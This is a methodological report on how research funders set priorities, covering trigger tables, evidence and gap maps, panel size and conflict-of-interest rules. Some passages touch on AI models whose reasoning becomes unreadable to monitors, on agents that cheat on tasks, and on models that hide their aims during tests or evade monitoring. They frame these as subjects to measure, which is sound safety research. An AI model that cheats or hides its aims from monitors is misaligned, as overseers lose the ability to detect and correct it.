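Many reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language, and a monitoring tool can search these steps for signs of misbehaviour. A horizon scan might identify the possibility that developers will switch to models whose intermediate steps people cannot read. A charity that funds safety research might rate the potential impact as substantial but put the issue at level 3 (tracking without action). The charity could then attach the following triggers, with thresholds invented for illustration.

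| Trigger | New level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer announces plans for such a model, or publishes results showing that one matches its current models | 4 | Fund a small comparison of other ways to monitor models |
| In a fixed test with planted misbehaviour, the share that a monitor catches by reading the steps falls from 95% to below 80%, and a second team confirms it | 5 | Open a larger call for proposals |
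| A leading developer releases such a model to the public | 6 | Pay for independent tests of the model immediately |

The first trigger gives the charity time to prepare, which it would lose if it waited for a release. The second specifies a number and requires confirmation, so staff need not argue about what counts as a serious decline. The second trigger would also catch a different problem, in which the steps remain readable but no longer show what the model is doing.

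One named person should check the triggers every month, and the charity should reconsider the issue after six months even if none has occurred. Developers might make the change without announcing it, in which case a trigger that relies on public information would fail. The charity could reduce this risk by asking developers directly and treating a refusal to answer as a reason to review its rating.

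## Evidence and gap maps

An evidence and gap map starts from existing studies, whereas the methods described so far depend mainly on what their participants know and care about. The map is a grid that shows the amount and quality of research on each combination of intervention and outcome. In a map on homelessness, for example, one row is addiction support and one column is housing stability. The cell where they meet contains the studies that measured how addiction support affects housing stability.

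The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds studies of development programmes, produced what is now the most common format for evidence and gap maps. The Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes, began developing a similar format in 2018, according to *The strategic use of evidence and gap maps to build evidence architecture* (White, 2021).

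### Building a map

*Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a map takes 6 to 12 months and needs one or two senior researchers and two junior ones. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment* (Finch, Featherston and colleagues, 2021) shows what each step of making a map involves. It maps research on protecting children from abuse in schools, care homes and other organisations.

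The team first chooses the rows and columns in consultation with the people who will use the map. White and colleagues recommend a few broad categories that do not overlap, and no more than about 25 rows and 25 columns. The main rows in the child protection map were prevention, disclosure, the institution's response and treatment. The columns included safeguarding practices, further maltreatment and children's wellbeing.

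The search covers several databases, and also registers of unfinished studies so that nobody pays for work already under way. Finch and colleagues found 6,318 records in ten academic databases and another 2,375 in registers, reports of official inquiries and other sources. At least two people independently screened each record against written rules. They read 256 full texts and kept 73 studies: 11 systematic reviews and 62 primary studies, which collect their own data. Three of the primary studies were only published plans. A map of a broader subject may start from 15,000 to 30,000 records.

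Next, coders assign each study to its cells and note details such as country and study design, which users can filter by. Campbell advises against coding whether the intervention worked, so a full cell may contain ten studies of a programme that failed.

Campbell recommends rating the quality of every study but does not require it. 3ie rates only systematic reviews. Snilstveit, Bhatia and colleagues (2017), in *3ie evidence gap maps*, explain that rating a primary study takes two to four hours and advanced statistical skills, so a map of 2,000 studies would take at least 4,000 hours. Finch and colleagues rated both reviews and trials, and found that ten of the 11 reviews were of low quality. None of the 49 completed randomised trials had a low risk of bias; 30 raised some concerns and 19 had a high risk.

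The finished map is usually an interactive web page. Each cell contains bubbles whose size shows the number of studies and whose colour shows the type of study and how much confidence it deserves. Clicking a bubble lists its studies.

Other fields design their maps differently. Environmental science has its own guidance for systematic maps. *Mapping reviews, scoping reviews, and evidence and gap maps (EGMs)* describes maps that present their results in ordinary tables and graphs. *Systematic mapping of threats to U.S. beef production* covers threats and leaves out formal quality ratings. Saran and White (2018), in *Evidence and gap maps*, cite a review of health research that found methods vary so much that people who commission a map cannot be sure what they will get.

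### Different kinds of gap

3ie calls an empty cell an "absolute gap", and filling it takes a new primary study. Finch and colleagues found no studies set mainly in sports clubs, religious organisations, youth detention or health care.

A cell with many weak studies needs a better study rather than another weak one. In the child protection map, 58 of the 62 primary studies took place in schools or early learning centres, so this setting looks well covered until the user checks the quality ratings. If the map didn't rate primary studies, users couldn't see from it that the setting still needs better ones.

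A "synthesis gap" is a group of primary studies with no good, recent systematic review. The right response is to commission one, which usually costs less than new trials. The first homelessness map had 264 studies, but only 21 were reviews, most of them about health.

Some gaps do not show up in any single cell. Snilstveit and colleagues describe a map of farming, forestry and land use in which studies usually measured effects on the environment or on people's welfare, but not both. Even if both columns were full, a government would still not know whether a forest programme that helps wildlife makes local people poorer.

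### Maps compared with expert opinion

The main advantage of a map is that other people can check it. A critic can name a missing study or show that one is in the wrong cell, while a panel member's score of 4 out of 5 gives a critic nothing to examine. The map also does not depend on who answers a survey.

Experts can badly misjudge how much research exists. The team that mapped research on preventing youth violence for a British charity, the Youth Endowment Fund, expected to find 400 to 600 studies but found more than 2,000. A panel asked to name neglected topics from memory could make the same mistake.

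But an empty cell may not be a priority, because the combination may be unimportant, make no sense, or be impossible to study ethically. Adding information about current practice can help identify the gaps that matter. *Advancing interactive evidence maps* (Burchett, 2024) combined 18 reviews of digital help for drug and alcohol problems with information on 40 such services in use or available in England. A widely used service that nobody has evaluated is a more urgent gap than one that nobody offers.

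The grid also reflects its makers' judgment. White and colleagues warn that stakeholders press for more categories because they want to see their own intervention named. Splitting a row with ten studies into five narrower rows may leave some of the new cells empty, although the amount of evidence is the same. Counts can also overstate the evidence. One study of housing support in five Canadian cities accounts for around 20 entries in the homelessness map because its team published so many papers.

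Maps go out of date quickly because they cover so much. Campbell recommends updating them every year, and systematic reviews every three years. Giving Evidence's *The evidence about institutional responses to child abuse* (web page, 2018, since revised) reports that a 2023 update of the child protection map added many more studies.

### Whether maps have changed funding

Funders have acted on a map in several documented cases. After 3ie found little evidence on how to increase demand for crop insurance, it used British aid money to fund 14 studies on the subject. The Centre for Homelessness Impact, a British research body, used its map to choose three topics for new systematic reviews. Later reviews also drew on the map, including *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use* (O'Leary, Coren and colleagues, 2025).

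White describes how Porticus, the foundation that commissioned the child protection map, compared the map with its own grants and found that much of its safeguarding work was in areas with little evidence. Porticus then paid for an evaluation in African countries of a programme that researchers had tested only in the United States. IMMANA, a research programme on agriculture and nutrition, went further and required applicants to use its map to justify their proposed studies.

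These cases show that a map can shape specific decisions, but not how often this happens. White was head of the Campbell Collaboration, and 3ie was reporting on its own work. Every commissioner in White's examples had planned a use for the map before ordering it. Such funders might have found the same gaps by other means, and nobody compared them with similar funders who had no map, so White's description of maps as a "proven way" to get evidence into use is too strong. The IMMANA rule is probably the easiest to copy, because it affects every application whether or not the funder studies the map closely.

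### Counting AI safety papers

AI safety researchers have begun to map their literature, mostly by counting conference papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, covers 55,794 papers from three large machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. The table shows the number of safety papers on selected topics in each count.

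| Topic | Silva and Oduro | LessWrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (models' internal workings) | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 398 | 457 |
| Monitoring | 18 | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 55 |
| Control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it tries) | 2 | 9 |
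| All safety papers | 2,182 | 2,328 |

Both counts show a strong concentration on a few topics. The low numbers are weaker evidence of neglect, because conference proceedings leave out preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety covers papers and blog posts, but Arb says it still mostly captures "legible work on legible problems".

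The totals also depend heavily on what counts as safety. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition and finds that safety's share of generative AI papers at leading conferences grew by a third, from about 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2025. In the LessWrong count, which covers all papers at its three conferences, safety's share grew sixfold over the same period, from 1.0% to 6.1%.

The number of papers on a topic can rise without more attention going to safety. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025 on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. The technique began as safety research and became a standard way to build products.

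The choice of categories determines which gaps a count can reveal. To find out whether safety research addresses racism, Silva and Oduro recorded whose harm each abstract mentioned. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, and none named Black communities. Part of this result follows from their definitions, which class most work on social bias as ethics rather than safety. *Brainrot* tracks harm to users' minds and finds that only 10 of 18,000 articles cover threats such as addiction and the loss of skills. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,178 papers on risk and reliability from leading companies and universities. The 2025 version of the study identifies gaps in research on AI in use, including in health care and finance.

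AI safety maps would go out of date even faster than those in social policy. Of the 2,328 papers in the LessWrong count, 1,743 appeared in 2025 or 2026, so a map completed at the end of 2024 would lack three-quarters of them.

### Mitigations and machine screening

Neither the LessWrong count nor Silva and Oduro's shows which failures each method is supposed to prevent. A review of proposed safeguards could help supply the rows for a grid that does. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 mitigations (actions that reduce a risk) from 13 policy and research documents and sorts nearly all of them into 23 groups. Testing and auditing accounted for 127 and model alignment for only nine, although alignment training is one of the largest research topics. The team points out that a mitigation with few mentions is not necessarily neglected. They did not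 assess whether any of the mitigations work, and they call matching them to specific risks a critical next step.

The team also tried using language models to extract mitigations from the documents, but the models sometimes invented, merged or missed items. They were more useful for suggesting which group an item belonged to, because a person checked every suggestion.

Silva and Oduro relied on models much more heavily. One model screened every title and abstract and kept 8,374 possible safety or ethics papers, which a second version of the model then examined more closely. To check the results, they ran a sample through a model from another company. The two models agreed on 98% of the decisions to keep or drop a paper, and on 85% of the later decisions about whether safety or ethics was a main aim of the paper. Most papers passed this later test, so much of the agreement on it could be due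 to chance.

One author then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the original label 96 times. This check cannot find mistakes that both models made. A better check would have people label a random sample without seeing any model's answer. White and colleagues recommended in 2020 that teams use machine learning only alongside human searching, screening and coding. Models have improved greatly since then, but people can still measure their errors with little work by labelling a random sample.

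### A grid for AI safety

The illustrative grid below has safety methods as rows and types of failure as columns. Each cell gives a result that studies could measure.

| Method | A user seeks help with a cyberattack | An agent cheats on its task | A model hides its aims during tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to behave well | Share of harmful requests it still carries out | Rate of cheating on tasks unlike those in training | Rate of misbehaviour when nothing suggests a test |
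| Monitoring by a second model | Share of attacks it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms | Share of planted cheating it catches | Share of planted deception it catches when the first model knows about the monitor |
| Reading internal workings | Whether warning signs appear before the harmful output | Whether signals separate cheating from honest mistakes | Whether investigators can find an aim that another team trained into the model |
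| Checking users' identities | Share of banned users who still get access | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Marking cells as "not applicable" stops readers from mistaking them for gaps. For the other cells, the organisers should decide what counts as adequate evidence before they start searching. A reasonable standard might be that:

- at least two separate teams tested the method, and one of them had no part in developing it
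- the tests covered models from more than one developer, all released in the past year
- the teams compared the same model with and without the method
- someone who knew how the method worked tried to defeat it
- the reports gave false alarms and other costs as well as successes.

Suppose the cell for monitoring and cheating contains eight studies, but the monitor's developers ran seven of them on one old model. The cell would look full on a simple count but would still fail this standard.

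Evidence from real use should have its own filter, because requiring it would leave almost every cell inadequate. Only 0.8% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count used evidence from deployed systems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes a lack of evidence on how much safeguards reduce risks in real-world conditions. To study hidden aims, researchers may have to rely on models they have trained to deceive. The map should label such studies, since a planted aim may be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

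### Showing the map to a panel

A panel can use a map to see where evidence is missing, then judge whether those gaps matter. White and colleagues see consultation on research priorities as a primary purpose of maps. An AI safety exercise could begin with a small map, because using all 105 areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues as rows would give more than four times the number Campbell advises. The organisers could cover one group of methods and start with studies from existing reviews.

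Panel members should propose their research ideas before they see the map, so that the grid does not limit what they think of. The organisers would then send them the map with a short summary of the findings in each cell, because study counts alone do not show whether a method works. Members could add missing studies, including unpublished ones, and mark each empty cell as important, unimportant or impossible to study. They would score the ideas only after this step, judging how much another study would add to what is already known.

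The organisers could easily test whether the map changes the panel's scores. They could randomly choose half the panel to score the ideas without the map and again after seeing it, while the other half sees it from the start. If the map hardly changes the scores, the next exercise could do without a map and save the months it takes to build one.

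## How stable expert rankings are

A panel's ranking can change for a good reason, such as new evidence. But it can also change because more or fewer experts answered, different experts answered, or the organisers collected and combined the answers differently. A funder who plans to support the top five items needs to know how easily other items could have taken their places.

### The number of experts

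The best-known test of panel size is in the sixth part of the series on the CHNRI method, where Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) reanalysed the scores that 91 experts had given to 205 ideas for research on newborn health. They wanted to know how many experts would have been enough.

The study used bootstrapping, which means resampling with replacement. Each expert drawn could be drawn again, so some appeared more than once in a sample and others not at all. For a sample of 15, a computer drew 15 times from the panel, ranked the 205 ideas by the drawn experts' scores, and counted how many of the resulting top 20 were also in the full panel's top 20. It repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

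| Experts in the sample | Median overlap with the full panel's top 20 |
|---|---|
| 15 | 12 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 55 | 15 |
| 90 | 16 |

Two random lists would share about two ideas:

overlap expected by chance = 20 × 20 ÷ number of ideas = 400 ÷ 205 ≈ 2

Even 15 experts therefore did far better than chance. Yoshida and colleagues also compared the order of all 205 ideas, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two lists have the same order. The median correlation reached 0.95 with 45 experts. The common advice to recruit 45 to 55 scorers comes from these two results.

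Yoshida and colleagues called a ranking stable if at least 15 of the top 20 ideas matched, and they admit that this threshold is arbitrary. Nothing special happens to an average at 50 experts. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, shrinks gradually:

standard error = standard deviation of the answers ÷ √(number of experts)

If experts split evenly between 1 and 0 on a criterion, the standard error of the score is about 13 percentage points with 15 experts, 7 with 55 and 5 with 91. Each extra expert reduces the error by less than the one before, but no particular number of experts is an obvious place to stop.

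The correlation of 0.95 offers limited reassurance because it covers the whole list, including ideas in 150th place that nobody will fund. With 55 experts, a typical sample still replaced five of the top 20 ideas. Some of those five may only have slipped from 20th to 21st place, which matters little unless the funder applies the cut-off strictly.

The study also drew every sample from the same 91 experts whose ranking served as the benchmark, so any mistake most of them shared would appear in both the sample's ranking and the benchmark. Two separate panels of 55 would probably share fewer than 15 of their top 20 ideas, because chance would affect both lists instead of just one.

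This kind of comparison can be misleading, as an earlier study shows. Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005), in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, resampled the answers of 23 experts with similar training to create imaginary panels of 1,000 and 2,000. They concluded that 23 experts were enough because the averages hardly changed. But a large resample only repeats the original 23 experts' answers, so its averages are bound to be close to the original ones.

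### Whether 45 to 55 is enough elsewhere

Yoshida (2019), in the doctoral thesis *Evaluation of the CHNRI Process for Setting Health Research Priorities*, repeated the analysis on three more exercises. The table adds the overlap expected by chance, calculated with the formula above.

| Exercise | Ideas | Scorers | Top-20 overlap by chance | Scorers needed to match 15 of the top 20 | Scorers needed for a correlation of 0.95 |
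|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn health | 205 | 91 | 2 | 55 | 45 |
| Maternal and perinatal health | 190 | 130 | 2 | 125 | 110 |
| Disability | 83 | 50 | 5 | 20 | Not quite reached with 50 |
| Quality of maternity care | 30 | 270 | 13 | 5 | 150 |

The figure of five scorers for maternity care means very little because that exercise had only 30 ideas, and two random lists of 20 would share about 13. Putting all 30 ideas in a reliable order took 150 scorers, probably because their scores were so close together (a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of four points). The exercise on maternal and perinatal health needed almost its whole panel on both measures. Yoshida suggests that this may be because of its broad scope, from abortion to the care of newborns.

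Yoshida concluded that the results varied too much to recommend a specific number of experts. Organisers still cite the original figure. *Setting stakeholder-led research priorities for advancing Sexual and Reproductive Health and Rights*, a 2025 exercise in Bangladesh, cites it to support having more than 50 participants for each theme. Song and colleagues, who had 42 scorers in their pandemic exercise, wrote that rankings converge with 40 or more.

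In his 2025 history of the method, Rudan writes that an independent group replicated the finding in its own priority-setting exercise. However, the study he cites, *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* by Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), resampled three Delphi surveys and did not set research priorities. Two of the surveys were about what reports of clinical trials should contain, and one was about which outcomes burn-care studies should measure.

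Manyara and colleagues counted how many items had exactly the same median rating in a sample as in the full panel. This does not compare rankings either, because many items can share a median of 8 on a nine-point scale, and matching every median would still not show which ten items came first. Samples of 60 participants matched 80% of the medians on average, though one survey needed 80 participants to reach that level. Doubling the sample from 80 to 160 added only three percentage points.

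The study therefore supports the view that extra participants bring diminishing returns, but it recommends a minimum of 60 to 80, not 45 to 55. Manyara and colleagues describe their results as only partly consistent with the CHNRI study. They calculate that the CHNRI panel would have needed 85 experts to reach 80% agreement, so requiring 16 matching ideas instead of 15 adds about 30 people.

### The choice of experts

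Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens also ranked the newborn-health ideas separately for different groups of scorers. The 53 scorers in high-income countries and the 38 in low- and middle-income countries shared only 8 of their top 20 ideas. The 61 researchers and the 30 other scorers, such as policymakers and health practitioners, shared 10 of their top 20.

Scorers in poorer countries were more optimistic on every criterion, by 7 points for answerability and 24 for equity. The two groups must also have disagreed about particular ideas, because their rankings differed and optimism alone would have raised all the scores without changing the order. A funder who saw only the combined ranking would not know that it was closer to the richer countries' ranking. In the lists that Yoshida and colleagues published, the full panel's top 20 includes 17 of the ideas in the richer countries' top 20, but only 11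 of those in the poorer countries' top 20.

Chance explains some of the gap, since randomly formed groups of 53 and 38 would also differ somewhat. One could test how much chance matters by splitting the 91 scorers at random into groups of those sizes 1,000 times and counting how often the two groups shared eight ideas or fewer. Yoshida and colleagues did not run this test, but they judged that the country gap probably reflects a real difference and that the gap between researchers and others is smaller.

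The make-up of the panel does not always affect the rankings much. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of the burn-care survey that found more than 90% agreement between participants from richer and poorer countries. Song and colleagues looked for clusters of like-minded scorers in their pandemic exercise and found none. Organisers can run such checks with little extra work once they have the scores.

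It is harder to check how people who never answered would have changed the rankings. Yoshida's thesis reports that 91 people scored the newborn-health ideas and 501 did not, and resampling the scores cannot recover the opinions of those 501. Yoshida and colleagues suggest comparing people who answered at once with those who needed reminders. If late responders rank the ideas differently, people who never responded may differ even more.

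In his history, Rudan makes the stronger claim that after about 45 to 55 knowledgeable scorers, a statistically significant change in the ranking is no longer possible, even if hundreds more join. The newborn-health data cannot support this, because they come from 91 people and resampling cannot add an opinion that none of them held. Two of the four exercises in the thesis, which Rudan co-supervised, needed more than 100 scorers on at least one measure. Adding 100 scorers from poorer countries to the newborn-health panel would probably have moved its top 20 towards their list. Larger samples also make small differences easier to detect statistically. It is safer to say that adding more experts of the same kind changes a ranking less and less.

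### Several panels with the same task

A more demanding test is to give the same task to several panels and compare their answers. In *Conducting Online Expert panels* (2011), RAND researchers randomly assigned 119 health-care researchers and practitioners to two panels of about 20 people and two of about 40, with a similar mix in each. The panels judged which of 11 features were important to the definition of "continuous quality improvement", a loosely used term for ways of improving health care. Members rated the features, discussed the results anonymously online and then rated the features again. A feature counted as important if more than two-thirds of a panel rated it above 3 out of 5.

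All four panels agreed on only five of the 11 features, accepting three and rejecting two. Their kappa was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.38 between the two larger panels and 0.24 between the two smaller ones, so panel size seems to have improved agreement a little.

Discussion reduced disagreement within the panels in 36 of 43 comparisons, but the number of features the four panels agreed on fell from seven to five. With so few features, this drop could be due to chance. Even so, agreement within a panel is poor evidence that another panel would agree. The AI security workshop and the Singapore Consensus each relied on a single group, so nobody knows how closely a second group would have matched their lists.

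RAND also developed appropriateness panels, which rate on a scale from 1 to 9 whether a medical procedure suits a certain kind of patient. *Engaging Patients and Caregivers Managing Rare Diseases to Improve the Methods*, a research protocol that uses a version of this method, notes that agreement between panels is rarely better than moderate (a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60), whether they meet in person or online. Its threshold for acceptable agreement between two panels is 70%. Some researchers now plan such comparisons from the start, as in *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care for Youth*, a protocol for analysing two panels separately and then testing how well their results match.

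Even perfect agreement between panels would not show that their rankings were right, because a mistake shared by the whole field would appear in every panel's list.

### Collecting and combining the answers

The same ratings can lead to different verdicts under different rules. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes two definitions of disagreement that RAND has used for appropriateness panels. Under the looser definition, a panel disagrees if at least one person gives a 1 and another gives a 9. Under the stricter definition, a panel disagrees if at least one person gives a rating from 1 to 3 and another gives a rating from 7 to 9. Organisers may also discard one extreme rating at each end.

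Suppose nine people rate a procedure 2, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median is 8, which is high enough for the procedure to count as appropriate unless the panel disagrees. Nobody gave a 1, so the procedure passes under the looser definition. The 2 makes it fail under the stricter definition, but it passes again if the organisers discard the extreme ratings. The organisers should therefore choose the rule before they see the ratings.

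*Setting a research agenda to advance maternal, newborn, and child health* describes an exercise in Ethiopia in which people scored questions online on one broad criterion, and a smaller group then scored them in person on four. The two rounds gave different scores, but the people, the format and the criteria had all changed, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the difference. The organisers averaged the two sets of scores because a single list is easier to publicise. Publishing both rankings alongside the combined list would show readers which items' ranks depended on the method.

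The order of the questions can matter too. *Identifying the top 10 research priorities for the school food system*, a British exercise with 134 items, showed each person the items in a random order so that no item would get fewer answers because it was always near the end. Two of the four exercises in Yoshida's thesis, including the one on newborn health, used the same order for everyone.

### How fragile the IAPS ranking is

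Forecasting new capabilities was the top area in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Its promise score is based on three importance ratings, all 5, and four tractability ratings with a mean of 4.25. The table shows what would have happened if one of the three importance ratings had been lower and everything else had stayed the same.

| Importance ratings | Mean importance | Promise score | Rank |
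|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 (actual) | 5.00 | 21.25 | 1st |
| 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 19.83 | 3rd |
| 5, 5, 3 | 4.33 | 18.42 | 6th |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.00 | 17.00 | Joint 14th |
| 5, 5, 1 | 3.67 | 15.58 | 23rd |

One person changing their answer from "strongly agree" to "neutral" would therefore move the area from first to sixth. If that person had skipped the question, the area would have been left out of the ranking, because O'Brien and colleagues excluded areas with fewer than three ratings on either question.

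The effect is much smaller where more people answered. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities, which came sixth. Lowering one of their importance ratings by two points would reduce its score from 18.59 to 18.06 and move it to joint eighth.

Only 13 of the 76 ranked areas had at least ten ratings on both questions, and eight of the top 15 had four or fewer on each. The three highest-ranked and three lowest-ranked areas all had only three or four. Averages of only a few ratings are more likely to be extreme, so some of these areas may be at the ends of the list partly by chance.

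The rule for choosing the top areas also affects which ones make the list. O'Brien and colleagues' published list of the 15 most promising areas is the top 15 by promise score, although they write that it includes only areas with a mean of at least 4 on both questions. Two of the listed areas have a mean below 4 on tractability. Applying the stated rule would replace these two, which cover interactions between AI agents and how language models reason, with areas on communication and transparency between agents and on aligning AI with diverse values.

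### Why 53 respondents are not a panel of 53

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about ten each. The survey covered 105 areas, so each area received about five assessments on average. The survey is therefore closer to a collection of small panels, each judging a different part of the field, than to a CHNRI exercise in which all 53 people score every idea.

People who rate different areas may also use the scale differently. A rating can be thought of as the sum of three parts:

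rating = the area's value + the rater's generosity + chance

If everyone rates every area, a generous rater raises all the scores equally and hardly affects the order. But if people choose which category to rate, one category can rank above another partly because its raters were more generous. People who choose a category because they work in it may also favour it.

Few people rated some of the areas, which affects some of the survey's main conclusions. O'Brien and colleagues take the high ranks of all the areas on interactions between AI agents as a sign of growing concern, but no more than seven people rated any of these areas. The four areas on the general theory of deep learning all ranked near the bottom, but only three people rated each. The low ranking of theory has somewhat better support from the provable safety category, where ten to twelve people rated each area and no area ranked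 higher than 45th. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

### Better designs for the next survey

Reaching 45 ratings for each of the 105 areas would take about 460 respondents rating ten areas each, nearly nine times as many as took part. The organisers could manage with fewer respondents by using the first round to choose a shortlist and then asking everyone to rate it. The same 546 assessments, spread over a shortlist of 12, would give each area about 45 ratings. Some respondents would have to judge areas they know less well, so the organisers should give them a short summary of the evidence and let them leave blanks.

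The organisers could also assign the areas. Respondents would say which categories they know, and the software would give each person about ten areas from those categories, starting with the areas that had the fewest ratings. If people's expertise were broad enough, every area would get about five ratings, and none would drop out for lack of answers. Everyone should also rate the same few areas, so that the organisers can estimate how generously each person rates and adjust for it. *Setting Global Research Priorities in Pediatric and Adolescent HIV* used a simpler safeguard, in which respondents chose at least two research areas that matched their expertise and the survey stayed open until each area had responses from at least 45 people.

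Publishing an interval with each score would show readers how uncertain it is, as Song and colleagues did for their pandemic priorities. For a promise score, a rough 95% interval is:

promise score ± 1.96 × √(T² × V₁ ÷ n₁ + I² × V₂ ÷ n₂)

Here I and T are the mean importance and tractability, V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two sets of ratings, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ratings. The formula assumes that the two sets are unrelated. O'Brien and colleagues published variances for the areas with the most and the least agreement, which allows a comparison:

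| Area | Ratings per question | Promise score | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16 | 18.59 | 17.0 to 20.2 |
| Building verifiable AI architectures | 12 | 13.06 | 8.2 to 17.9 |

Verifiable architectures ranked 45th, but the scores at either end of its interval would put it 11th or 71st. Its low rank doesn't show how sharply the experts disagreed, and a funder might want to hear from both sides before ruling it out.

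Intervals are unreliable for areas with few ratings, which need them most. All three importance ratings for forecasting new capabilities were 5, so their variance is zero and the formula gives the mean an interval of zero width. Resampling has the same problem, since drawing from three 5s can only produce 5s. The organisers should therefore set a minimum, perhaps ten ratings per question, and list any area below it separately as not yet ranked.

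Tiers would describe the remaining areas more accurately than exact ranks. The organisers could resample the respondents 1,000 times and record how often each area reached the top 20. Areas that did so in at least 90% of the samples would form the top tier, and those that did so in fewer than 10% would form the bottom tier. A funder could then choose within a tier on other grounds, such as cost or applicant quality, without treating a half-point gap as meaningful.

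## Conflict-of-interest rules from clinical guideline panels

Resampling can show how much a ranking depends on chance, but not whether the raters stood to gain from the ranking. Panels that write clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on how to treat a condition, have detailed rules about such conflicts of interest. A guideline can change how much of a drug a company sells or how often surgeons perform an operation, so the people who know the subject best often have a stake in what it recommends.

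A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as income or reputation, could distort someone's judgment on their assigned task. WHO's 2014 handbook for guideline developers advises against the phrase "potential conflict of interest" because the conflict exists whether or not it biases the person's judgment. An interest is a conflict only if it is relevant to the guideline. Shares in a company that makes antiviral drugs, for example, would be a conflict for a guideline on influenza but not for one on broken bones.

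Financial conflicts involve interests with a monetary value, such as salaries, consulting fees, research grants, patents and shares. WHO also counts the financial interests of a panel member's partner and children. A person has an intellectual conflict when their academic work may have attached them to a particular view, for example because they ran one of the main trials the panel has to assess. The two kinds overlap, since a researcher whose method becomes popular may also win promotion and grants. WHO describes non-financial conflicts as ubiquitous and not inherently bad, but still wants panels to manage them.

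### What the rules require

The US Institute of Medicine (2011), now the National Academy of Medicine, set standards that many guideline organisations have since cited. The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline developers, issued nine principles in 2015. The table compares the Institute's standards with WHO's rules and the Network's principles, as described in the American College of Physicians' *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest* (2015).

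| Subject | Institute of Medicine | Guidelines International Network | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | In writing before the organisers choose the panel, including intellectual interests | Public and easy for guideline users to find | In writing before any work begins, with a published summary |
| Chair | No conflicts | No direct financial or relevant indirect conflicts; if this is impossible, an unconflicted co-chair leads | No financial conflicts, and no intellectual ones if possible |
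| Other members | No conflicts if possible; conflicted members at most a minority | Every effort to avoid conflicted members | No conflicts if possible; conflicted members at most a minority |
| Handling of conflicts | Members sell affected investments and leave company advisory boards | Conflicted experts may join discussions, but nobody with a direct financial conflict decides on a recommendation | Anything from a published declaration to exclusion from the panel |

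Recusal means that a member steps back from the decisions their conflict affects. WHO's handbook gives the example of an expert who owned more than $5,000 of shares in the maker of an antiviral drug. She stayed on the panel but was absent from all discussion of antivirals and had no part in the recommendations on them. A member with a less serious conflict may join the discussion but not help formulate the recommendation.

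WHO's internal manual bars commercial funding for guidelines and lets company employees contribute only when their information is essential. In those cases, all interested companies must get an equal chance to contribute, and their employees may never attend the meetings where final recommendations are made.

Newer work mostly refines these rules. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* describes a 2022 framework by Akl and colleagues that separates a person's own interests from those of their institution, such as a hospital that would sell more of a service. *Clinical Practice Guideline for Rehabilitation Nutrition 2026*, from Japan, restricted members' voting on questions relevant to their academic interests. A European guideline, *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults*, followed the 2015 principles more loosely. Its groups were told about relevant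 conflicts before each discussion, but nobody was barred from voting because of a conflict. Nobody extracted data from their own study or assessed its quality.

### Whether conflicted authors recommend more

The main evidence on whether conflicts affect recommendations is *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a 2020 Cochrane systematic review by Nejstgaard and colleagues. It covers 21 studies of guidelines and three other kinds of document. The risk ratio in the table is the share of documents with financially conflicted authors that favoured a drug or device, divided by the share of documents without such authors that did.

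| Type of document | Documents analysed | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Drug advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

If 40% of guidelines by unconflicted authors recommended a drug, a ratio of 1.26 would mean that about 50% of those by conflicted authors did. With the interval for guidelines alone, that second figure could be anywhere from 37% to 68%, so conflicted authors might even recommend the drug slightly less often. Only the combined result is statistically significant by the usual standard, and the reviewers chose that analysis after seeing the data.

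Fifteen of the 21 studies also compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as covering different drugs. Even a reliable association would leave the cause unclear, because a company may prefer to hire experts who already like its product. The evidence, none of which concerns lists of research priorities, justifies caution about financial conflicts but does not reliably estimate how much damage they do.

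The evidence on intellectual conflicts is more limited. In one study of 12 guidelines, those with radiologists among their authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening (confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). WHO's handbook cites other research in which doctors tended to recommend procedures they perform, while multidisciplinary panels were more conservative.

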